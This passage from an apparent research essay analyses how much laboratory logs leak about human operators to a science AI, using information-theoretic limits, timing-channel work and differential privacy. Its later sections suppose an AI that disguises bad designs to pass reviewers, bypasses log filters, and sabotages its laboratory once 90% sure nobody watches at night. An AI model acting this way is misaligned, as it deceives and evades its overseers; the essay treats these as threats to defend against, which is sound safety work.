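These results also show that a weak audit method can underestimate leakage. The older method's first choice was right for 5.1% of the profiles, which is about 12.1 bits of min-entropy leakage out of the 16.4 needed to pick one account from 89,000. The language models correctly identified 55% of the profiles when 90% of their answers had to be right, which is at least 15.6 bits. An audit with the older method would have given a valid lower bound, but one 3.4 bits below the language models' figure. Part of the gap arises because the older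 method was given only the listed attributes.

Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' histories into two parts, at least a year apart, and matched a third of the users with 99% precision. The older method matched almost none. In discussions of films, they identified 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both halves of their data and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more, both at 90% precision.

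Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they use AI. In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave 33 of them to an AI agent with web access and judged that it correctly identified nine of the scientists, mostly from descriptions of their research. They had to check these matches by hand and could not confirm them all with certainty. They caution that the LinkedIn results probably overstate the risk to a typical anonymous user, because everyone in that test had publicly linked their accounts.

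All of this evidence comes from text, so it bears most directly on labels, comments and file names. It doesn't show that language models are better than a specialised classifier at reading timestamps. Rewriting may reduce leakage from free text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined a language model with measurements of writing style to identify who wrote news articles, then used the model's reasoning to guide a rewrite that kept the meaning but made the author harder to identify. A laboratory could rewrite its labels in the same way and repeat the audit.

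The auditor's model should be at least as capable as the AI that will receive the logs, with the same background information and as much time to reason. A restricted science AI that has read little human writing might learn less from the labels than a general language model would. The audit would then overstate what that AI can use, but it would still give a lower bound on what the records contain. A low score from an older model is much weaker evidence that the logs leak little, and the laboratory would need to repeat the audit whenever it connected a stronger AI.

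## Upper limits that designers could certify

An upper limit on what the records leak has to come from how the laboratory makes and filters them, because a failed attempt to identify the operators doesn't prove that the records leak little. A designer who can prove such a limit could publish it as a certificate, a short statement that other people can check.

### What a certificate has to specify

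A certificate for the example laboratory might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Secret | Anything about the people who prepared, ran or supervised the experiments |
| Records released | One table showing how many runs fell into each of 12 categories |
| Number of runs | 10,000, fixed in advance |
| Assumptions | The AI receives nothing else that depends on those people |
| Ceiling | 121 bits of min-capacity |

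Changing any entry can change the ceiling. If the laboratory released a similar table for its next 10,000 runs, the ceiling for the two together would be 242 bits. If the number of runs depended on how many people were off sick, the total would also reveal something about absences. The ceiling is a min-capacity because mutual information and capacity can understate how much a record helps someone guess, as Wu and colleagues found with decryption times.

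The assumptions need the most care, as the history of encryption software shows. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026) reviews the rules that programmers follow to keep a program's running time from depending on its secret key. Engineers have relaxed the strict version of these rules several times, usually for speed or convenience, and researchers eventually exploited every relaxation. Leaks also appeared in places the rules didn't cover. A Microsoft compiler turned carefully written code into a program whose timing depended on the key, and Brumley found a new leak in how two widely used encryption libraries load private keys. A laboratory's filter could fail similarly if it removed every timestamp from a file and the storage system then added a new one.

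The sample certificate also leaves out the scientific results, which contain their own traces of the operators, such as pipetting errors. If each run returned 300 readings of 16 binary digits, 10,000 runs could carry up to 48 million bits. A useful upper limit for the results would require assumptions about how operators affect the measurements, such as the share of variance they account for.

### Releasing less

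The 121 bits in the certificate come from counting the possible outputs. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in the channel's columns. Each entry is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of columns:

Min-capacity ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs)

This limit requires no knowledge of the operators or their habits.

Suppose the designer deletes the start times and free text, leaving each run's record with one of four duration classes and one of three error codes. Each run then has 4 × 3 = 12 possible records. If the AI receives all 10,000 records in order, there are 12^10,000 possible outputs, so the upper limit is 10,000 × log₂ 12, or about 35,850 bits.

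If the AI receives only the totals, it sees 12 numbers between 0 and 10,000 that add up to 10,000. Any 11 of them determine the last, so there are at most 10,001¹¹ possible tables. The upper limit falls to 11 × log₂ 10,001, or about 146 bits.

That count includes impossible tables, such as one with 10,000 runs in every category. Each possible table corresponds to one way of arranging 10,000 runs and 11 dividers in a row, with the dividers separating the 12 categories. The exact number of tables is therefore the number of ways to choose the dividers' 11 positions out of 10,011, and its base-2 logarithm is about 121 bits.

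| What the AI receives about 10,000 runs | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Every record, in order | 35,850 bits |
| Totals in 12 categories for each of 50 weeks | 2,965 bits |
| Totals in 12 categories for the whole archive | 121 bits |
| The number of runs with an error | 13.3 bits |
| Whether more than 2% of runs had an error | 1 bit |

Cryptographers use the same kind of counting for *bucketing*, which delays each of a computer's answers until one of a few preset times. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) proved an upper bound on the min-entropy leakage from the timings of a system that uses blinding, which randomises each message before decryption. They also proved that an encryption method that hides messages from any realistic attacker still does so when the attacker can see the timings, if the system uses both blinding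 and bucketing.

*Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks* (Doychev, 2016) gives a simple version of the limit. With blinding, each timing is an independent draw from probabilities fixed by the key, so their order carries no information about the key. Only the number of timings in each bucket matters, and n timings in b buckets can produce at most (n + 1)^(b−1) different sets of counts. With two buckets, a million timings leak at most 20 bits.

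The argument also applies to a laboratory where one unknown person with fixed habits does all the runs independently. Anyone who has the totals could list the runs in a random order, and that list would be as realistic as the original. The ordered records therefore leak no more about that person than the totals do, and the 121-bit ceiling applies to both.

In that case, the ceiling can be lower still. The chance of exactly 5,000 errors in 10,000 runs is at most 0.8%, whatever the person's error rate, so the largest entry in the column for that outcome is far below 1. Replacing each 1 with the highest probability that any habits could give that outcome lowers the ceiling for 12 categories from 121 bits to about 62.

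### When the order matters

Order matters again when operators change between runs. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people does each of 10,000 runs, and one is always quick while the other is always slow. The ordered list of durations identifies the operator of every run, revealing 10,000 bits, while the total number of quick runs reveals at most 13.3 bits. Deleting the order therefore protects operators in a laboratory with a normal staff rota. The 121-bit ceiling for totals still holds there, because it is based on the number of possible tables, but the 62-bit ceiling does not.

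Neither figure usefully limits what the records can reveal about who is behind one pseudonym in the example laboratory. That identity contains only 4 bits, so the records could reveal all of it under a ceiling of 146, 121 or 62 bits. Counting possible outputs gives a useful limit only when there are fewer than 16. One record with 12 possible values has a ceiling of 3.6 bits, but the totals from two such records have 78 possible values and a ceiling of 6.3 bits. For a field with only two values, the totals stay below 4 bits for up to 14 runs.

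A limit like Köpf and Smith's is more useful in cryptography because a key can be hundreds or thousands of bits long, so losing 20 of them may be tolerable. In a laboratory, a ceiling of 121 bits is more informative about large secrets than small ones. It covers everything the table could reveal about people, including general facts about how they work. An observer could learn an estimated 226 bits about decision patterns from the microscope archive, so a 121-bit ceiling would meaningfully restrict an AI that might otherwise receive equally rich records.

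### Rounding times when the AI chooses the experiments

Blinding also prevents an attacker from choosing what the computer processes. A science AI that requests its own experiments has more control, so rounding the times may achieve very little.

In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos construct a system that has only two possible timings but still gives away its whole secret. The attacker chooses a position in a secret string of binary digits, and the timing shows whether that digit is 0 or 1. An attacker who asks about each position in turn recovers the whole string. Similarly, an AI could request 64 different protocols from the same operator, see only "quick" or "slow" for each, and learn 64 separate facts about that person, or 64 bits. If it didn't know which protocol each timing came from, it could learn only the number of slow ones,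 which reveals at most log₂ 65, or about 6 bits.

Terauchi and Antonopoulos point out that a capacity figure would not reveal this problem, since two possible timings give a capacity of only 1 bit. That limit applies to a single request. Adding the capacities over 64 requests gives the correct ceiling of 64 bits, but a designer who used Doychev's formula for blinded timings would certify a ceiling of 6 bits.

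Bucketing can still help against some attackers who choose their inputs. Terauchi and Antonopoulos consider a login program that compares a guess with the password one digit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The running time shows how many digits were right, so an attacker can find a password of 64 binary digits in 64 guesses. If the program answers only at one of four preset times, no attack is certain to succeed within about 262,000 guesses.

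They also say that bucketing works when the timing does not depend on anything the attacker chooses, though it may depend on the secret. A laboratory's total run time does not meet this condition, because it combines the time a person takes with the length of the machine steps in the protocol the AI requests. Suppose an operator always takes the same time to load a plate, somewhere between 1 and 16 minutes, and the AI sees only whether the whole run took more than 20 minutes. By requesting machine steps of different lengths, the AI can halve the range with each run and find the loading time in four runs.

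A better design rounds the loading time separately, to "up to 8 minutes" or "over 8 minutes", before adding the machine's time. The AI then learns at most 1 bit about that fixed loading time, however many protocols it tries. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove a similar result for programs, showing that rounding only the part that depends on the secret can protect a system that rounding the total cannot.

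### Release on a schedule

A laboratory can remove some human timing from its metadata by fixing the work schedule. If a robot starts every run at a preset time, the start time no longer shows when the operator was ready. In the GPT-5 protein experiments, incubating every plate for 30 hours, the longest time any plate took, would have removed the variation caused by other people's use of the machines. The AI would then not have needed the incubation times to interpret the results. This change would have added up to ten hours per plate and possibly altered the chemistry.

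A laboratory can also let people work as they like but control when their results leave. Suppose the example laboratory deletes the timestamps and sends the AI 40 results each weekday evening, in an order planned beforehand. As long as every batch is ready, the time of release reveals nothing about anyone. Occasionally a batch will be late, and the AI will see that it is missing. Over 250 working days, any combination of evenings could be missed, so the pattern could carry up to 250 bits.

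*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a general way to limit the information that a system leaks through the timing of its outputs. A mitigator delays the outputs, and it can meet any chosen limit if the user accepts slower performance. In one version, the mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it then. After each failed prediction, it switches to longer intervals.

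Suppose the laboratory doubles the wait between releases after each missed release, and the batches grow to match. The first seven misses could come no earlier than days 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127, so at most seven fit into 250 working days. There are fewer than 2⁴⁴ ways to place up to seven misses among 250 days, so the pattern of misses carries less than 44 bits. This scheme could slow the AI severely, because after seven misses it would wait 128 working days for its next batch. Holding a few days' results in reserve would make misses rarer but would delay every result.

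*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) compared bucketing with this doubling method on a small program. The program's running time depended on a secret number and on an input the observer knew, just as an AI would know which protocol it had requested. The 1,023 possible secrets fell into ten groups with different timings, and the timings leaked 2.7 of the secret's 10 bits.

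Bucketing with two preset times left at least seven groups that an observer could distinguish by comparing timings across known inputs, though there appeared to be only two. By the entropies the researchers report, the leak fell only to 2.4 bits. Doubling left four groups and a leak of 1 bit, with a performance overhead of 39.9%. The researchers' own method, which looks for the best protection within a given overhead limit, merged the timings into two groups with an overhead of 43.1%.

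### Adding noise

Noise can protect individual operators when the aim is to publish statistics, but noise added separately to each record only slows the leak of a fixed secret, as blinding did in the circuit that Backes and Köpf analysed. Differential privacy instead limits how much the whole release can leak.

Take two archives that are identical except that one contains operator K's real records and the other has any other possible contribution in their place. A release is ε-differentially private for whole operators if, for every output y and every such pair of archives D and D′:

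P(y | D) ≤ e^ε P(y | D′)

*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that this implies a limit on mutual information. If X_K is K's contribution and X_others is everyone else's, then:

I(X_K; Y | X_others) ≤ ε nats ≈ 1.44ε bits

A nat is the unit of information that results from using natural logarithms, and it equals 1.44 bits.

In the proof, we fix everyone else's records and write mutual information as the average of log₂(p(y|x) / p(y)), where x is K's contribution. p(y) is an average over all the contributions K could make. Each of these gives y a probability of at least e^(−ε) times p(y|x), so p(y) is also at least that large. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε, and its logarithm is at most 1.44ε. The same inequality limits the min-capacity to 1.44ε bits, because no entry in a column can exceed e^ε times any other.

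With ε = 0.5, the release leaks at most 0.72 bits about K's contribution. If a fact about K affects the release only through K's records, the release can multiply the chance of guessing that fact by at most 1.65.

This takes a lot of noise. Suppose the laboratory wants to publish the number of runs with an error. K did about 625 runs, so replacing K's contribution could change the count by up to 625. A standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 625/ε. For ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,770. If 2% of the 10,000 runs had errors, the true count would be 200, and noise that large would make the published figure useless.

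Protecting one run instead of one operator would reduce the standard deviation to 2.8, but K's 625 runs together would then have a limit of 451 bits, which barely protects K. The choice of what to protect also matters for the method that Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas (2022) present in *Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining*. It samples the cases in a business process log and adds noise to the timestamps, so that releasing the log raises the chance of singling out an individual by no more than a set threshold. They tested the method on 14 real logs and measured how much useful information each one lost. They focus mainly on processes that involve customers, who might each appear in only a few cases, whereas a laboratory operator might appear in hundreds.

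### Why noise doesn't hide facts about people in general

Differential privacy works much better with more people. If 1,000 laboratories like this one pooled their records, there would be 16,000 operators, 10 million runs and about 200,000 errors. The noise needed to protect one operator would stay the same, but it would change the count by less than 1%.

A restricted science AI could learn a lot about humans from such accurate statistics. Suppose people make errors on 1.9% of morning runs and 2.1% of afternoon runs, with equal numbers of runs in each. The laboratories could publish a noisy error count for each time of day, with ε = 0.5. The AI would still see clearly that people make more errors in the afternoon, even though the two counts together could leak at most 1.44 bits about any one operator's contribution, given everyone else's.

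The method is working as defined. It compares archives with and without one person's data, and a fact about 16,000 people stays true when one person's data is removed. An operator, like Dwork's smoker, can therefore be well protected while the AI learns about humans in general. Designers who worry about general knowledge would have to withhold the statistics or use a ceiling that counts possible outputs.

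According to *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022), the mutual-information limit assumes an observer who knows every entry in the dataset except one. That is the worst case if operators' contributions are independent, but not if they share habits. If the same person taught all 16 operators to pipette, one average could reveal something about each of them, even though no individual changes it much. The limit for a habit they all share is 16 times as high, or 11.5 bits at ε = 0.5.

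*Achieving Dalenius' Goal of Data Privacy with Practical Assumptions* (2017) directly limits what the output reveals about each individual. It ranks a limit on the most revealing output as stronger than a limit on the average across outputs. To apply this approach to a laboratory, the designer would have to say which shared habits the observer might expect.

Repeated releases weaken the protection. If a laboratory published a new noisy count of the same runs every week, an observer could average out the noise. The limits for separate releases add up, so 50 weekly counts with ε = 0.5 each have a combined limit of 36 bits per operator.

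### Processing after release

An AI might spend months analysing what it receives, or pass it to a stronger model. If neither has any other source of information about the secret, this can't increase the leak. Let X be the secret, Y the released record and Z anything computed from Y, perhaps with the help of random numbers. The *data-processing inequality* states that:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Once we know Y, Z adds no information about X, so Y and Z together provide exactly I(X;Y). Z alone can't provide more than the two together, so an upper limit on I(X;Y) also applies to any information about X extracted by processing Y.

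Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, proved a version for min-entropy leakage. When the output of one channel feeds into another, the combination leaks no more than the first channel, but it can leak more than the second. In the earlier example with one very busy operator, the start time leaked zero bits about the operator by this measure but 0.85 bits about the project. A designer who measured only the last step, from operator to start time, would have missed the leak about the project.

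Min-capacity avoids this problem because Espinoza and Smith show that the min-capacity of the combination can't exceed that of either channel. The designer can therefore certify the last filter before the AI without modelling the people, machines and software that come before it. If the filter reports only one of 12 categories per run, each run can leak at most 3.6 bits about anything upstream.

A certified limit can fail if the AI combines the release with side information. For example, a certificate that the code letters A to P leak zero bits about operators' names would stop being true once the AI obtained the list matching letters to names. The data-processing inequality would still hold, but it covers what the AI computes from the letters alone.

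A ceiling based on the number of possible outputs would be safer. With 16 possible letters, it would be 4 bits from the start and would remain valid when the AI found the list. It limits how much the record adds to what the AI already knows, not how much the AI knows in total.

### What the limits cost

In cryptography, Doychev could calculate when a small leak was worth accepting. Making one decryption program take the same time for every key increased its running time by 125–155%. Allowing two possible timings was faster, and the user could compensate for the leak by choosing a longer key. With one way of generating keys, 30 extra bits on a 2,048-bit key were enough. In two realistic cases, the leaky version with a longer key needed 10–30% fewer instructions than the constant-time version.

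A laboratory can't compensate in this way, because it can't make an operator's identity longer. Lowering the ceiling therefore means accepting delays or losing data. The most restrictive table above, which shows only whether more than 2% of runs had errors, would barely help an AI explain a strange result. Even the full totals don't show which experiments had failed transfers, so the AI could mistake a dispensing fault for a chemical effect. Nobody has measured how much such losses would slow a science AI, and the GPT-5 experiments changed too many things at once to show it.

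Some data can improve the science without reaching the AI. For example, the laboratory can correct measurements for each operator's average and then delete the names. But if it calculates each average from the same results it corrects, each operator's corrected results add up to zero. Someone who contributed two results to a batch would have values such as +3.1 and −3.1, which the AI could recognise as a pair. The laboratory can avoid this by estimating each operator's average from separate reference samples that the AI never sees.

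Correction can also remove real effects. If one operator prepared all the samples with a new compound, subtracting that operator's average would erase the compound's effect along with the person's. Rotating operators between projects prevents this, and it also makes it harder to recognise people by their projects.

Some laboratories aren't allowed to delete the metadata. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require secure, computer-generated audit trails showing the date and time of operators' entries and of any action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries. Laboratories must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself and make it available to inspectors, and a signed record must show the signer's name and the time of signing. These rules cover records that the agency's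 other regulations require, such as those supporting an application to sell a drug, so much exploratory research falls outside them. Where the rules apply, a designer can't meet a leakage limit by rounding the original timestamps or removing names from the only copy.

### A log that the AI never receives

The law governs what the laboratory keeps and shows to inspectors, but it doesn't require the laboratory to give the same log to an AI that analyses the results. The laboratory can therefore keep a complete log with operators' names and send the AI a separate, filtered version. Kalinin and colleagues' proposal to log almost everything would be compatible with this, as long as the detailed log stayed inside the facility.

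This arrangement seems to be the best option, because people could still trace faults, train staff and correct measurements. The certificate would apply to the filter, so it would stay valid however detailed the internal log became. But it would depend on the AI having no access to that log. An AI that can run commands on the laboratory's computers, or an operator who pastes part of the log into a message, could bypass the filter.

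Answers to the AI's questions are a less obvious route for leaks. When the AI asks about an odd result, someone may look up the answer in the full log. If staff choose from 12 standard replies, each answer can carry up to 3.6 bits. Because the AI chooses its questions, the designer has to add up the limits for all the answers, and 100 answers could carry 358 bits, nearly three times the ceiling for the whole table of totals. A single typed reply of 200 characters from an alphabet of 64 could carry 1,200 bits.

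## Whether a count of bits measures the danger

A typed reply of 1,200 bits could carry ten times as much as a table of run totals, but that doesn't make it ten times as dangerous. It might be entirely about a clogged nozzle. The case for limiting leakage in bits depends on three premises:

1. An AI that knows less about humans is less able to mislead them.
2. Laboratory metadata is a real source of that knowledge.
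3. Bits measure the knowledge well enough to set a limit.

### Why an AI might be safer knowing less

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) imagine an advanced AI that designs transit systems. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the AI knows nothing about what people approve of, but an AI that does know may have produced designs that only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

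On one account, when an AI models humans, its outputs have more mutual information with the human judgement that people use to check them, so the check is less independent.

Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then 90% likely to be good, and each review gives people 0.53 bits about whether the design is good. If the AI learns to disguise bad designs so that reviewers pass 60% of the bad ones, a design that passes is only 60% likely to be good, and each review gives people 0.09 bits. The AI might need to know very little about the reviewers to do this. If they always skip the same one of eight checks, 3 bits are enough to identify the skipped check.

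Keeping the AI ignorant of humans doesn't fully solve this problem. Developers who keep adjusting an AI until its designs pass will also favour versions that happen to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers change the system, not every time the AI works on a problem.

Another concern is that a programming error could reverse an AI's goal, which would probably be worse if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned abstract puzzles. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for an AI to hide its activity, manipulate people or exploit their oversights.

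Kumar and Garrabrant report no experiments and don't consider their arguments decisive. They also conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a leakage limit, since any limit above zero allows some knowledge of humans.

### What people lose by keeping an AI ignorant

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant in 2021, objects that avoiding human models also means giving up useful human oversight. People can judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results, which may catch problems the results don't show. But an AI that learns from such feedback also learns about the people who give it. Shah suggested that feedback on reasoning might increase what a physics AI learns about humans tenfold, though he made up that number as an illustration.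 For a sales AI, which has to understand people anyway, he thought the increase might be 1%.

Shah also sees these bits as a benefit. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit about what people want halves the number it has to choose from, so an AI with fewer of these bits will be less useful. Shah thinks developers would accept this loss only in unusual circumstances, such as strong global coordination or one developer being far ahead of the rest.

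Garrabrant replies that an AI trained without feedback on its reasoning may develop ways of thinking that nobody understands, while one trained with that feedback may learn enough about people to manipulate them. Garrabrant is unsure which risk is greater and wants researchers to work on both approaches, particularly on avoiding human models, which gets less attention.

By the time of the debate, he had also come to prefer an argument that was not in the essay. People who inspect an AI's internal workings might be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about humans, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI that is thinking about humans means to help or manipulate them. An AI that never models humans would therefore be easier to monitor. Shah agrees that modeling humans makes an AI harder to monitor, but is more optimistic that monitoring can succeed.

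An AI's ignorance of humans may also be temporary. Shah accepts that a science AI with no knowledge of humans might be safer if it were only somewhat more capable than people. But a far more capable one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about humans and could do so quickly. Garrabrant agrees that nobody should rely on this protection forever. Even an AI that knew nothing about humans might reason about agents in general and plan against whoever was running it.

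Shah's objection is weaker against removing metadata than against avoiding human models altogether. Supervisors can keep the full log while the AI receives a filtered copy, so they can still check its work as well as before. But the checking can leak far more than the log. If a scientist approves or rejects each of 10,000 proposed experiments, those decisions can carry up to 10,000 bits about human judgement, about 83 times the ceiling for the table of totals. Even if the scientist approves 90% of the proposals, the limit is about 4,700 bits.

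### What metadata adds to an AI's other sources

The choice of research questions also reveals what people want. A request that selects one project from 1,000 equally likely ones carries about 10 bits about the laboratory's priorities, and those bits are more directly about human preferences than the bits in an unexplained pause in a log. In Blevins and Quigley's data, a molecule's structure alone gave about 5.6 bits about its author. Some tasks can't be described without information about people. A transit system, for example, has to suit its passengers.

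Text written by humans probably reveals much more about people than laboratory logs do. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Training on human text already gives a model most of the information that logs could reveal about people in general, so limiting the logs to keep that information out makes sense only for an AI that learned science without such text. Its designers might have to withhold scientific papers too, since people write papers partly to persuade other people.

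An AI can't learn local facts from general reading, such as how long a laboratory's staff take to respond to an alarm, so the laboratory's own records may be its main source for them. Metadata therefore matters most when the AI has had little other contact with humans or when the dangerous fact concerns the particular people around it.

### One bit about the night watch

Suppose an AI is considering sabotage that would cost its laboratory $1 million, but anyone watching would stop it before it did any damage. The AI will try only if it is at least 90% sure that nobody is watching at night, and it starts out 50% sure. We assume this starting estimate is accurate, so half of all laboratories like this one have nobody watching at night.

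Without more information, the AI does nothing. If the log shows whether anyone watches at night, it leaks 1 bit, and the AI acts whenever the log shows nobody watching. This raises the expected damage from zero to $500,000.

The same laboratory's measurements might leak roughly 40 bits about its 16 operators' average pipetting errors, if operators account for 5% of the variance and each contributes 625 measurements. This leak adds no damage if the AI can't use those errors for anything.

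The log might also contain only clues to whether anyone is watching, such as a slow response to a night-time alarm. The table includes clues that are right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent.

| What the AI learns | Leakage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 operators' average pipetting errors | 40 bits | $0 |
| One clue about the night watch | 0.28 bits | $0 |
| Two clues about the night watch | 0.46 bits | $320,000 |
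| Whether anyone watches at night | 1 bit | $500,000 |

One clue can make the AI 80% sure that nobody is watching, which is not enough for it to act. A second clue that agrees with the first can make it 94% sure, which is enough. The second clue adds less information than the first, but all of the damage results from adding it.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions, which score guesses by their usefulness and can express the differences in the table. The AI could score 1 for acting unseen, −9 for acting while someone watches and 0 for doing nothing. It then benefits from acting only when it is more than 90% sure that no one is watching. The bit about the night watch raises its expected score from 0 to 0.5, while the 40 bits about pipetting leave it at 0.

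Alvim and colleagues suggest that such scores could represent money. Additive leakage would then be the attacker's expected profit from the information, which the attacker could compare with the cost of obtaining it.

However, the attacker's gain does not always equal the victim's loss. Suppose the AI is already 95% sure that nobody is watching. It would act even without seeing the log, so learning the truth adds nothing to the expected damage. The AI still benefits, because it avoids being caught in the other 5% of cases. The designer has to decide whether losing that chance to catch it counts as harm.

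Someone must therefore specify what the AI might want, what it could do and how bad the result would be. The score of zero for pipetting errors is also a judgement, and it would be wrong if the errors helped the AI recognise an operator who never checks the alarms. Alvim and colleagues warn that nobody may know the value of partial information in advance. For example, a person's favourite dish seems harmless to reveal until medical researchers link that food to a disease.

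Min-capacity limits the improvement for every non-negative gain function, but a limit of 121 bits still allows a record to reveal the answers to 121 yes-or-no questions, which could include whether anyone watches at night. A limit of 0.1 bits would give real protection, keeping the expected damage in this example to about $40,000, but very few useful records could meet it.

The designer could instead make the released records equally likely whether or not anyone watches at night. The records would then leak nothing about that fact, even if they revealed a lot about pipetting. This requires a list of dangerous facts, which may be incomplete.

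Garrabrant said in the debate that he did not mean mutual information to be the test of whether an AI models humans, though he thought a good test might resemble it. One problem with using mutual information is that an AI that understands physics shares a lot of information with any physicist, even without a model of one.

### Limits in bits per second

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when it needed computers that could safely hold files at several levels of secrecy. A program with access to secret files could signal their contents to a program without access through a covert channel, for example by slowing the machine down in a pattern. The department published its criteria for secure computers, the Orange Book, in 1983 and made them a department standard in 1985. They include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which gives three rates.

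| Rate of leakage | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a computer to count as "secure" | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing such channels further could be very costly |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit the channel's use where possible | Administrators could detect and correct serious leaks |

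These reasons concern the speed and cost of computers more than the harm a leak would do. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledged that no specific policy justified the values of 0.1 and 1. It recommended analysing the threat in each setting, and gave two examples.

The first is a system that processes up to 10,000 secret satellite images of crops, each of about 2 million bits. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect the channel if it ran for longer. The center considered this rate tolerable.

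The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel carrying 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before all of it leaked. The acceptable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of 5 million.

The center also left out channels that only trusted administrators could use, because those administrators could disclose secrets more easily in other ways. By the same reasoning, a designer might not bother to limit what logs reveal about people in general if the AI reading them was trained on human text.

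The US government no longer gives a universal number for the acceptable rate of a covert channel. Under *SC-31*, a security control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation estimates each channel's maximum rate and decides for itself what rate is acceptable. None of NIST's standard baselines includes the control.

### Where the comparison with covert channels fails

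The old limits would permit almost any leak from a laboratory. The example laboratory's 10,000 runs took 50 weeks. In that time, a channel at 0.1 bits per second, the rate at which the guideline recommends auditing, could carry 3 million bits. Releasing every record in order would leak at most 35,850 bits, or about 0.0012 bits per second. That is 1/84 of the auditing rate, yet such a release could identify the operator of most runs.

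Leakage rate is a natural measure for large collections of secrets, such as the satellite images. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail only if information leaks at a high continuous rate from those that fail after leaking a small, fixed amount. A system that must hide an operator's identity or the night watch is of the second kind.

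Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that a channel's long-run rate can badly understate the leak when the secret is small. In their example, a channel sends its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two, its third in four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero because each bit takes twice as long as the one before. But it sends the first four bits without error in 15 units of time, and four bits would be enough to identify one of 16 operators.

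They propose adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how long the message is, how much time it might have to leak, and how accurately it would have to arrive to be a threat. This suits the night watch well, because the message is 1 bit long, it matters only until the rota changes, and the AI needs to be 90% sure of it. A laboratory that drew a new random rota every week would need to keep the AI below 90% certainty for only a week at a time, provided old records gave no clue to the new rota.

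Covert channels also involve a deliberate attack. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a malicious user exploits them to receive data above their clearance, and may need error-correcting codes to send even one bit reliably. Laboratory operators aren't trying to send anything. The threat of an audit might deter a spy, but operators will have habits regardless.

Someone has also already decided which military files are secret and who may read them, so the engineers only have to stop leaks. Nobody has classified facts about human behaviour by how much they would endanger an AI's overseers if the AI learned them. Many of these facts also stay useful indefinitely. At 0.002 bits per second, a session key expires before it has fully leaked, but the answer to a yes-or-no question about how people behave could leak in 500 seconds and remain true for centuries.
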